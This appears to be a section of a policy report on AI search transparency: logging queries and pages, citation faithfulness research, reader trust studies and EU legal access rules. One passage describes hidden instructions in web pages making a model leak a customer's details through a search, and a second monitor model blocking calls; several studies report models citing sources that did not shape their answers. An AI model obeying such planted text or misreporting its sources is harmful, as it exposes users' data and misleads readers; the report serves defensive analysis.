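Copilot's records suit a company that wants to know whether someone used Copilot to open a file of salaries. They would be nearly useless for explaining a wrong answer about heat pumps, since the administrator would learn only that Copilot had searched the web. Claude's search tool gives the developer the query and the pages, but the developer has to record separately which user asked.

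Such a log can also miss events if the software that writes it is faulty. According to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, a flaw that Microsoft fixed in August 2025 had left some file access unrecorded, and Microsoft did not notify its customers.

### Records of hidden instructions

Search records can reveal attacks as well as mistakes. OpenAI advises developers to log the model's tool calls, review them and consider showing them to users, partly because web pages can contain hidden instructions. In OpenAI's example of the stolen customer record, anyone who expected a search about a company's value would notice the customer's name and email address in the log.

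Logs can help people discover a leak and prevent the next one, but only after the query has been sent. To stop leaks before they happen, OpenAI also suggests having a second model read each call before it runs and answer "block" or "allow", with a reason of a few words.

To find out which page caused the leak, the developer needs the text of the pages. Claude's search results would give their addresses, but the attacker could remove the hidden text before the developer opened the page. Copilot's records can mark the file or email in which Microsoft's software detected hidden instructions, but only for attacks that the software recognises. An AI auditor that reads a complete record would also read the hidden text, and might follow the instructions in it.

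### What fuller records would cost

Storing search results is cheap. At Anthropic's figure of 10 kilobytes for an average page, the 43 results of one well-documented ChatGPT search would take up about 430 kilobytes. A million searches of that size would need about 430 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

Privacy is harder to protect. A full record of the heat-pump search would include the woman's old city and the kind of house she owned, and a record of the ibuprofen search would show that someone has kidney disease. If an assistant reads a company's email, the record will also include things written by people who never used the assistant. Deleting such records after a while is therefore the better default. OpenAI keeps developers' stored requests for 30 days unless a developer has arranged for it to keep nothing, so an auditor who arrived in the second month would have only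 what the developer had saved.

Who can read the record matters as much as how long it lasts. The woman learns little from seeing her own search, but an archive of everyone's searches would be valuable to a thief or a curious employee. If the record leaves out the messages, as in Microsoft's example, security staff can check who opened a file without reading everyone's questions.

A complete record would also contain copies of other people's articles. Publishers might object if companies passed these to outside auditors, particularly articles that readers normally pay for. Companies could reduce the problem by storing only each page's address, the time and a hash, a short code calculated from the text. If an auditor later obtained the page from the publisher, a matching hash would confirm that the text was the same. If the page had changed, the auditor couldn't recover the old version from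 the hash.

The largest cost may be people's time. At about three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, reading one average record from the SearchAuditor study would take over three hours:

```
65,100 tokens × 0.75 ≈ 48,800 words
48,800 ÷ 240         ≈ 203 minutes
```

SearchAuditor took about three and a half minutes per record with GPT-5.5, while a single reading by the same model took 39 seconds. A company could run the faster check on many answers and have people read only the steps it flags, as long as they remember that it flags the wrong step more than half the time.

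Most everyday searches are much shorter than these. In the heat-pump case, the model ran two searches and read three passages, which the woman could look through in a minute or two. She could find the mistake in the first query alone, because it contains the word "England". Claude's search tool returns that query to developers in plain text by default, so an app could show it to her above the answer.

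## Do citations show what shaped the answer?

A complete search record shows which text a model received, but not how much each page affected the answer. A link after a sentence may not show this either. In an essay or a newspaper, a link usually points to where the writer found the fact, but a language model can also write the sentence from what it learned in training and then link to a page that happens to agree.

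### A citation added afterwards

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks a model for the capital of Germany. The model has two documents. The first states that the capital is Berlin, and the second that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. But the model may instead answer from what it learned in training, then look for a document that agrees and cite the first one. The paper calls this post-rationalization. The reader sees the same sentence and the same link in both cases. The model might also cite the second document because it contains the word "Berlin", even though that document doesn't support the claim.

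Under their definition, a citation is faithful only if the document was in the model's context, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on the statement. Earlier research had concentrated on whether the document supports the statement, which anyone can check by reading the page.

*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing tool with a "faithfulness" score, a name that causes some confusion here. The score measures support: the tool splits an answer into claims and checks each one against the retrieved text. An auditor who saw a score of 95% would know that the text supported nearly all the claims, but not whether the model had used it.

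### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested how Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them, chooses its citations. For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then added a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different document and asked again. The phrase alone contains no facts, so if the model now cited the altered document for it, the model had probably just matched the words.

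| Document that received the phrase | How often the model then cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's summary says that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. That figure is the share of altered documents that the model cited in one version of the test, not the share of Command R+'s ordinary citations that were unfaithful. The percentages leave out cases where the phrase didn't reappear in the second answer. With random documents, the model cited 116 of the 936 that remained, which is 9% of the 1,344 that the researchers had altered.

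Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. When they asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in its context.

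They also ran the same context without the planted words, a control that the first experiment lacked. It mattered most for documents that the model had already cited for something else. With the words planted, the model cited those documents somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the words, it cited them every time, because the researchers had selected documents it already cited. Wallat and colleagues counted only citations for the planted phrase, so this doesn't overturn their 55%, but they had no control to show how much of that 55% the phrase had caused.

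The results are easier to interpret for relevant documents that the model had not cited, because the control rate is zero by design. The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered document.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
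| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The last three models are search agents that other teams trained from the same Qwen model, using rewards for correct final answers. That training did not make their citations noticeably more faithful, and R-Search did slightly worse than the original Qwen model. The experiment could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points. The agents received five fixed passages instead of searching, so they might behave differently with pages they found themselves.

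These rates are far below 57%, but the two experiments used different models and different rules for choosing and counting the planted words. The lower rates therefore don't show that citations have come to reflect more accurately what shaped the answer.

Neither test measures the total share of unfaithful citations. Qwen would have passed if it had written "Heath Ledger" from its training and kept citing the Ledger article. A citation that moved doesn't prove that the first one was unfaithful, since the model may have used the Ledger article the first time. The planted words also make a passage about the Joker look slightly more like evidence. The tests do show that a few matching words can be enough to determine which source a model cites.

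### Removing sources and measuring the change

A more direct method is to remove a source and see whether the model would still give the same answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a way to do this for many sources at once. They separate corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to write it. Their method measures the second kind:

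1. Divide the context into sources, such as single sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them and record how probable the model now finds its original answer.
3. Repeat this with other random selections.
4. Give each source a weight, so that adding up the weights of the sources present predicts the result as closely as possible.

The calculation uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the answer. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%. Unlike probabilities, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so adding weights together cannot produce an impossible value.

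In an invented example with three sources, removing one at a time gives these results:

```
sources present    log-odds    probability    drop in log-odds
A, B and C            2.0          88%
B and C              −1.0          27%        3.0 without A
A and C               1.8          86%        0.2 without B
A and B               2.0          88%        0.0 without C
```

A affected the answer most, B slightly and C not at all, but the model can still cite B. If B contains the claim, a reader who follows the link will find it there and have no reason to suspect that A had 15 times as much effect.

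If the three effects simply add up, the weights are 3.0, 0.2 and 0, and the log-odds with no sources at all are −1.2:

```
log-odds = −1.2 + 3.0·A + 0.2·B + 0·C      (1 if present, 0 if removed)
```

A real context can have hundreds of sentences, and removing them one at a time takes a run of the model for each. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that usually only a few sentences matter for a given statement, so their method favours giving most sentences a weight of zero. In one case, it needed only 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences. They tested it on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with questions and news summaries. Deleting the sentences it ranked highest lowered the probability of the answer at least as much as deleting those other methods chose.

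### When two pages contain the same fact

Removing one source at a time fails when sources overlap. Suppose A and B both state the amount of a grant, and either page is enough for the model to get it right:

```
A and B present     2.0
A removed           1.9
B removed           1.9
both removed       −1.0
```

Removing either page lowers the log-odds by only 0.1, so neither seems to matter, yet removing both lowers them by 3.0. Random deletions avoid this mistake because some of them remove both pages. An ordinary fit to all four results compares the average with A to the average without it:

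```
average with A:      (2.0 + 1.9) / 2 = 1.95
average without A:   (1.9 − 1.0) / 2 = 0.45
weight of A:         1.95 − 0.45     = 1.50
```

B gets the same weight, which is a much better description, but a sum of weights still can't show that either page alone is enough. With both pages removed, the fitted weights predict log-odds of −0.3 instead of the actual −1.0. Web searches often produce this kind of overlap, since dozens of pages may repeat one press release.

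*ProvenAI* (2026) describes a case in which a model was given ten documents and asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two documents listed as evidence in a human-made answer key. When the researchers removed the documents one at a time, removing one of the two cited documents had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the list of citations. A change in the citations alone counted, so some of the seven may have had no effect on the answer itself.

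Removal tests that edit only the final context also miss any influence the removed text had on the search. In the Glasgow case, suppose a tester deleted "lives in Leeds" from the final context but kept the three passages about England. The answer would hardly change, so the memory would get a weight near zero. If the tester instead deleted the memory before the first query and ran the search again, the query would no longer mention England and the model might read different pages.

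### Running the test from outside

Testing a commercial assistant this way requires the exact text the model read and a way to run the model again without part of that text. Chat apps offer neither, and Anthropic encrypts the page text that its search tool gives developers.

The tester also needs the probability of the original answer, which many services don't supply. The tester can instead estimate it by counting how often the answer comes back in repeated runs, but this is slow. In the first example, about a dozen runs with A and a dozen without it would probably reveal the drop from 88% to 27%. Detecting the drop from 88% to 86% for B would take several thousand runs with B and several thousand without it.

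Researchers can still test commercial models if they supply the extra text themselves. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models general-knowledge questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to end each response by naming any information they had relied on. They also asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion but at most once in the four tries without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model did not give that answer with the suggestion, or gave it at least three times without it. They excluded the cases in between.

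Nine of the models named an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 named 55% of the influential ones and 23% of the others. The overall score is the average of two rates, for naming influential suggestions and for leaving out the rest:

```
GPT-5.5:      (55% + 77%) / 2 = 66%
GPT-5 mini:   (71% + 35%) / 2 = 53%
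```

Guessing would score 50%, and none of the eleven models scored above 66%. The test involved users' suggestions rather than web pages, so these figures don't show how faithfully the same models cite search results. They do suggest that asking a model what it relied on is a poor substitute for a removal test.

Training can make a model better at reporting what influenced its answer. Zhou and colleagues used the results of removal tests to correct the last line of a model's own responses, then trained the model on the corrected versions. The score of a small Qwen model rose from 49% to 86%. The training examples included retrieved passages, the output of search tools and user suggestions. Training on suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting the other kinds of influence. The trained model still got about one case in six wrong, mostly by naming a source that agreed with its answer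 but hadn't changed it. Another version, trained to acknowledge the influence in its written reasoning, scored 74% there but only 50% in the final answer, which is the part users read.

### Do the cited pages support the claims?

Citations often fail the easier test too. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public search and deep research products. The set had 168 debate questions and 135 questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Software collected the answers from the products' websites, split them into statements and downloaded the sources. A language model then judged which sources supported which statements.

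Citation accuracy is the share of citations that link to a page supporting the cited statement. It was between 40% and 68% for the search products Perplexity, Bing Chat and You.com. The table shows the accuracy of the deep research tools and GPT-5's ordinary web search as of August 2025.

| Product | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | One-sided answers to debate questions |
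|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

Some of these figures need caution. The paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. The results for Perplexity are hard to reconcile. Its average report had about 30 statements, about seven of them relevant to the question, and about six citations, 58% of them accurate. If 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support, nearly all the accurate citations must have been attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The judge's decisions about support also correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators.

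An answer counted as one-sided if it lacked either a statement in favour or a statement against. Some questions invited this, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which an assistant can answer by listing reasons. But Venkit and colleagues also found that GPT-5 deep research could give one-sided answers for opposite sides of a debate when they reversed the question's wording. Two people could read opposite reports, each with accurate citations, and the links would not show either of them what the other had read.

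The products have changed since then. The 2026 study of donated logs measured the share of claims that a citation supports, not the share of citations that are accurate, so it can't show whether citation accuracy has improved.

### How readers respond to links

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested whether links make people trust an answer more. They recruited 4,927 American adults in spring 2024 and showed each one answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. The text came from Google's AI answers and was the same for everyone. One group of 814 saw it without links, and another of 785 saw it with them.

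The links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12, which are both small effects. The evidence for the effect on trust is moderate. When the researchers randomly reshuffled participants between the groups by computer, a difference at least that large appeared about 3% of the time (p = 0.03).

Within the group that saw links, Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a bad one. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant, and they conclude that links increase trust even when they are invalid. The evidence for this is fairly good for broken links, since the data make a drop as large as 0.09 unlikely. Only two questions used a working link to an irrelevant page, and their margin of error was about 0.13 points either way, so an irrelevant link could have cancelled the whole gain in trust from showing links.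 The experiment also changed only one link per answer, so it can't show how people would react if every link were bad.

In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), visitors to a website typed their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed models with web search, and could vote for the answer they preferred. In seven weeks, the researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. People tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations.

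For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. They then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning a vote. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, one extra unit of either kind, on the study's standardised scale, raises the predicted chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

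Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Models that write better answers may also cite more pages, both relevant and irrelevant, and people may have voted for the answers rather than the citations. But if readers had often opened the links and voted against answers with irrelevant ones, the two coefficients should have been further apart. Training models on such votes might teach them to add links whether or not the pages support the answer.

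### Does it matter where the claim came from?

A citation can be useful even if it doesn't show what shaped the answer. Readers mostly want to know whether a claim is true, and a page that supports it lets them check. People also write facts from memory and look up sources afterwards. A link to the Heath Ledger article is just as useful to a reader if the model could have named the actor who played the Joker without it. This argument seems right for a single factual claim, provided that the page supports the claim and the reader opens it.

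Citations are less convincing evidence of what shaped an answer when the answer makes a choice. Suppose an assistant recommends one heat pump out of twenty because of an advertisement written to look like a review. The answer gives the pump's price, noise level and warranty, each with a link to the manufacturer's specifications. A reader could check every claim and find nothing wrong, but the links don't include the advertisement. Only a removal test, in which the assistant answers again without the advertisement, would show that the recommendation depended on it.

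What shaped the answer also matters when someone uses the model as a second opinion. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the model agrees with a user's answer only because the user suggested it, its agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a model that repeats one web page. Wallat and colleagues add that documents in law and medicine can be so complex that checking whether they support a claim is difficult in itself.

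Supporting citations therefore help readers verify an answer, while faithful ones help explain why the model gave it. That explanation matters to a developer tracing a mistake, an auditor looking for commercial influence or a publisher whose reporting the model used. Faithful citations can also expose attacks. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in a context to change a model's answer, their method ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A search for supporting pages could easily miss such instructions, because they don't have to contain evidence for the answer they produce.

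### Better ways to show sources

A provenance display could use one label for pages that support a sentence and another for pages that changed the answer. Google describes its links in AI Overviews as pages that support what the answer says, so they belong under the first label. The second label would require more computation, because the provider would have to run the model dozens of extra times. But those runs only score an existing answer rather than write a new one, and a provider could wait until a user asked for them.

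The two kinds are also useful together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a model judged the correctness of its own answers more accurately when it saw only the most influential sentences than when it saw the whole context. If the sentences that produced a claim don't support it, the model may have misread them, and the display could show the user a warning.

Warnings change how people react, though not necessarily for the better. Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting, with green for content that Google had found similar material for elsewhere and orange for content where it had found conflicting material or none. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Trust was another 0.34 points lower when people saw only orange highlighting than when they saw both colours. That may have been sensible, because the researchers had put orange on claims that other web pages disputed.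 But Li and Aral measured how much people trusted an answer, not whether people could tell its sound claims from its doubtful ones.

Neither they nor Miroyan and colleagues tested highlighted source passages or visible search steps. Researchers could compare these by planting errors in a set of answers and showing some readers ordinary links, others the exact passage cited for each claim, and others the search queries. They would count how many errors each group found and how many correct claims it rejected. The passages should help most with claims that the cited page doesn't support, and the queries with errors caused by searching in the wrong place. A display would work if it lowered trust in false claims but not in true ones, even if average trust fell.

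## European law: access for auditors and researchers

A researcher trying to find out whether an advertisement changed ChatGPT's recommendation would need the text the model read, which ChatGPT does not show. From January 2027, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) will let some researchers ask OpenAI for internal data of this kind. The DSA regulates online services that carry other people's content or help users find it, and it places extra duties on the largest services. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in that group.

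### How ChatGPT became a search engine

The extra duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. OpenAI reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT for the six months to March 2026, and its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to September. Both figures count only people who used its search features. The Commission relies on companies' own counts, but ChatGPT would have qualified even if OpenAI had reported three times the true number.

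According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months from the notification to comply with the duties, "i.e. by January 2027". Press reports disagree about the date. Hajdari, in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, gives the end of November 2026, and PPC Land (2026) gives the end of December. On the Commission's timetable, OpenAI does not yet have to comply in early December 2026. Once the duties apply, breaches can cost it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

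Under the DSA, a search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results "in any format", according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. An answer written by a model could be one such format. But a search engine must also be an intermediary service, and the main kinds of intermediary under the DSA transmit or store information that other people provide. Joan Barata, a visiting law professor in Porto, told Tech Policy Press in October 2025 that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of these kinds. His objection has some force because ChatGPT writes its own sentences. The Commission did not address the objection in its announcement. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts in several ways, "including by searching the web".

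### What each duty could reveal

Several of the duties could expose hidden search steps, but mostly to regulators and researchers:

| Duty | Who gets the information | What it could include | What a user gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34 and 35) | Regulators, and the public in edited form | How ChatGPT generally writes queries, selects results and uses memories | Any changes OpenAI makes to reduce a risk |
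| Independent audit (Article 37) | The auditor and regulators, and the public in edited form | Queries, results and memories, if the auditor asks for them | Nothing directly |
| Option without profiling (Article 38) | Nobody | Nothing | Possibly a search that ignores memories |
| Data and explanations for regulators (Article 40(1) and 40(3)) | The Commission and the Irish regulator | Queries, results, memories and how the software handles them | Nothing directly |
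| Access for vetted researchers (Article 40(4)) | Researchers approved by a regulator | Internal data, such as queries and discarded results | Published findings |
| Access to public data (Article 40(12)) | A wider group of researchers | What anyone can already see | Published findings |

Risk assessments concern patterns across many users. OpenAI must look for risks to matters such as fundamental rights, elections and public health. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it must do so every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 34, as reproduced in Legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires companies to consider their recommender systems and "any other relevant algorithmic system". That phrase seems to cover software that rewrites queries and filters results.

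Routinely searching in English might be a systemic risk, though one out-of-date address in one woman's memory would not be. Jiang and colleagues found that ChatGPT often searched only in English when asked questions in Chinese. If it did the same for Slovak, few Slovak newspapers would reach the model. This could harm media pluralism, which the DSA lists as a systemic risk. OpenAI would have to assess the risk and take reasonable measures against it, such as searching in both languages. Slovak users would then get answers from different sources, but they still might not see the queries.

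The auditor is an independent organisation that OpenAI pays. It can demand any relevant data, including complete search records if OpenAI keeps them. But its task is to check whether OpenAI complies with the DSA, and it may decide that policies and samples are enough for that. Article 42 gives OpenAI three months after receiving the audit report to publish it along with the risk assessment, and allows OpenAI to remove confidential parts. The public may therefore not see the first reports until 2028.

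The rules on recommender systems, software that suggests or ranks information, apply only partly. Article 27 requires companies to explain the main criteria these systems use and how users can change them, but Freshfields, another law firm, describes this as a duty of online platforms. PPC Land writes that a designated search engine must disclose its ranking parameters, which goes further than the wording of Article 27.

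Article 38 does name search engines, and requires them to offer "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that is not based on profiling, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Profiling means automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their preferences, health or location. Lawyers could argue about whether ChatGPT profiles a user when it adds "vegan" to a restaurant search. If the user stated the diet, ChatGPT may only have repeated it, but the case for profiling is stronger if ChatGPT inferred the diet from months of recipes. The DSA also defines a recommender system as something an online platform uses, so it is less clear how the rule applies to a search engine. OpenAI could answer that users can already turn memory off, and if regulators accepted that, it would comply without showing anyone a query.

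Regulators get the widest access. Article 40 of the DSA, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, lets the Commission and Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, demand data and explanations of how a company's algorithms work and how it tests them. They could ask, for example, how OpenAI checks whether an outdated memory has changed a query. The regulators may use the data only to monitor compliance with the DSA and must take trade secrets into account, so the public might learn little of what they find.

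### Two routes for researchers

Article 40(4) lets researchers request internal data:

1. They apply to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, which is Ireland for ChatGPT. They can also apply through their own country's regulator, which makes a first assessment and sends the application on.
2. The Irish regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests, disclose their funding, can protect the data and need it to study a systemic risk. If they qualify, it sends the company a request.
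3. The company has 15 days to object. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken its security or the protection of its trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative.
4. The regulator decides on the objection within another 15 days.

Suppose a university team wants to know how ChatGPT searches when people in Poland ask about an election. It could request the search queries, the pages found and the pages passed to the model for 10,000 such questions, without account details. OpenAI might object that listing the pages passed to the model would reveal how its filter works, and offer totals for each website instead. The team would learn which newspapers' pages were passed to the model, but it couldn't check how OpenAI had counted them.

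The team would find it harder to justify requesting users' memories, which can include information about their health. It might do better to ask OpenAI to mark each query that drew on a memory, without disclosing the memory.

A more basic problem is that Article 40 does not require a company to keep the text its software passed to the model. If OpenAI deletes that text after each answer, it can truthfully object that it has nothing to hand over.

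Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see in the service. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, apply directly to the company. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* gives the example of a library of public posts, which suits a social network. Conversations with ChatGPT are mostly private, so its public data may be little more than the conversations users have chosen to share.

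Researchers can sue to enforce this right. In a case against X, a Berlin court held that they can sue in the country where they are based, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for several breaches of the DSA. X is challenging the fine, but in April 2026 it submitted a plan for complying with Article 40(12), according to a June report by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (*Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator*, 2026).

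### Do the duties cover chats that don't search?

ChatGPT searched the web in only a small share of the turns in the donated logs. If the DSA's extra duties cover only those turns, they leave out most ChatGPT use.

*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) draws on a Politico report to give a narrow reading of the DSA's scope. On this reading, a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, even if it contains misinformation. OpenAI draws the same boundary in its user figures. According to PYMNTS, a spokesperson confirmed that they cover only search.

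Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), who work at the technology policy advisory agency AWO, suggest a broader reading in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. OpenAI must assess the risks of its service and its "related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be one of these. The Commission also mentioned related systems when it described its new investigative powers, but only "where applicable".

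The argument is strongest for conversations that lead to a search, because the query comes from the conversation and nobody could assess the search properly without looking at that conversation. It is weaker for conversations that don't lead to a search, such as a request for help with a poem.

Vermeulen and Lemoine also make an argument that does not depend on the chat function being a related system. They argue that how OpenAI designs its model, from the training data to the ranking of its output, affects the quality of the information people get when they search. OpenAI might therefore have to examine the model itself, even if its duties cover only risks that arise in search.

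Earlier designations give some support to the narrow reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. PPC Land reports that the Commission designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for public broadcasts. Both services combined public and private functions, and the public one justified the designation. But the Commission has also opened an investigation of X over Grok. Minutes of a January meeting, published as Bundesnetzagentur's *Öffentliches Protokoll über die 7. Sitzung des Beirates* (2026), describe the concern as X's failure to assess risks properly when it introduced the chatbot, particularly the spread of intimate images without consent. A chatbot's output can therefore matter under the DSA even when it is unrelated to search, at least if the chatbot is part of a designated platform.

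The hardest case is a question that ChatGPT should have searched for but didn't. For example, someone might ask who is standing in an election and get last year's candidates from the model's training data. On the narrow reading, this answer could fall outside the extra duties because no search took place. But deciding when to search is part of how the search feature works, and failing to search can leave the user as badly informed as a poor query. It would therefore make little sense to assess only the searches that ran.

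The Commission will have to draw the line as it supervises ChatGPT, and a court may then review that decision. This could take years. The shopping platform Temu was fined almost exactly two years after its designation, according to PPC Land's timeline.

### AlgorithmWatch's request for Google's data

The rules for vetted researchers took effect in late October 2025, when Google Search was already a designated search engine. *Stronger enforcement of the Digital Services Act through data access* (2025), by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the new procedure. AlgorithmWatch submitted a request the week the rules took effect. It had already tried on February 17, 2024, the date originally planned for the rules, with a request about chatbots before the European Parliament elections. The rules then took another 20 months to take effect.

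AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* says the organisation wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overview. AlgorithmWatch fears that news sites will lose so many visitors that they can no longer afford to produce reliable information. Google says it has assessed the risks of AI Overviews, but AlgorithmWatch complains that the details are unknown.

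Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is "already using" vetted access. The page they link to, a press release from AlgorithmWatch, describes only a request. The German regulator, which received it, does not name applicants in its reports, but its totals give some idea of what happened:

| | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 9 | 9 |
| Withdrawn | 6 | 6 |
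| Sent to Ireland | 1 | 3 |
| Rejected, of those sent to Ireland | – | 1 |
| Still open in Ireland | – | 2 |

No application made through Germany had succeeded by June, so AlgorithmWatch had received no data from this request. Bundesnetzagentur's *Status Quo DSC* (2026), a set of slides from May, shows that the German regulator had no applications left to review. The applicants who withdrew did so because they could use the route for public data. That route would not have helped AlgorithmWatch, because Google doesn't publish how many people leave its results page for a website. Its request was therefore probably one of the three sent to Ireland, and either still open or rejected. Neither AlgorithmWatch nor the regulators appear to have announced an outcome since.

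Even if AlgorithmWatch's request succeeded, it would not reveal how AI Overviews search. AlgorithmWatch asked for data on visits to websites, which could show harm to publishers but not the sub-queries. To study fan-out, researchers would have to ask for the sub-queries and the pages each one returned, which Google might call trade secrets.

In April 2026, Italy's communications regulator asked the Commission to assess Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode under the DSA after newspaper publishers complained, according to Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026). If the Commission investigates, it can require Google to explain how both features select their sources.

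### What people can ask for themselves

The DSA gives users no right to see the search record behind their own answers. The GDPR comes closer, because Article 15 gives people a right to access their personal data and to learn why a company uses it and which recipients, or types of recipient, it is disclosed to. If the company didn't collect the data from the person, it must also share what it knows about the source.

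The DSA applies only in the EU, so it does not cover the woman in Glasgow, but the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, with a similar right of access. Her request should cover the memory about Leeds. It should also cover the first search query, because that query reveals something about her home, if the company still holds it and can link it to her.

Her right to the rest of the context is less certain. The list of pages the assistant opened for her is arguably information about her, as a browsing history would be, but the text of an official page about grants is not, and neither are the provider's general instructions in the system prompt. A company can also withhold information if disclosing it would harm other people's rights, which can include trade secrets. She might therefore get the query and the memory, which would be enough to find the mistake, but not the three passages the model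 read.

Companies normally have a month to reply and can take two more for complex requests. If she applied at the end of December and the company took all three months, the file would arrive around the grant's March 31 deadline. She would still have to notice the word "England" in it before she could ask the company to correct the memory. The GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected, though ChatGPT users can often do this faster in the settings.

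The right of access is more useful to researchers who combine many people's files, as the studies of donated data did. A company might resist a large number of coordinated requests. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the EU's top court has ruled that even a person's first access request can be abusive. Someone who requests their own data to understand a model's answer has a good defence against that accusation, but donors who make a request only because a researcher pays them might face more questions.

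### The AI Act and rules elsewhere

The AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems, does little to make retrieved context visible. Its general transparency rules, in Article 50, require providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated content. Article 50 also has rules for deepfakes and some published texts. A company could follow all of these rules without showing users any search queries.

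Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. A web page that a model reads for the first time while answering a question is not training content, so the summary need not mention it. The Act also has rules on logs for high-risk systems, which include some that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. An assistant that answers a homeowner's question about grants would not normally count as high-risk. Reed Smith notes that the Council and Parliament have agreed amendments to the Act. None of the duties described here, whenever they take effect, requires a company to show users the text an assistant retrieved.

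The UK's order on Google's AI search features, described earlier, also requires the company to publish a plain-language explanation of how it gathers and uses publishers' material, according to the British Copyright Council. Google has nine months from June 2026 to comply.

German media regulators decided on July 14, 2026 that German media law applies to AI Overviews (Digital Policy Alert, *Commission on Licensing and Supervision issued decision finding German media law applicable*, 2026). That law already requires large search engines to explain the main criteria they use to select and present content. If this duty extends to AI Overviews, Google would have to describe its criteria but not list the pages used for each answer.

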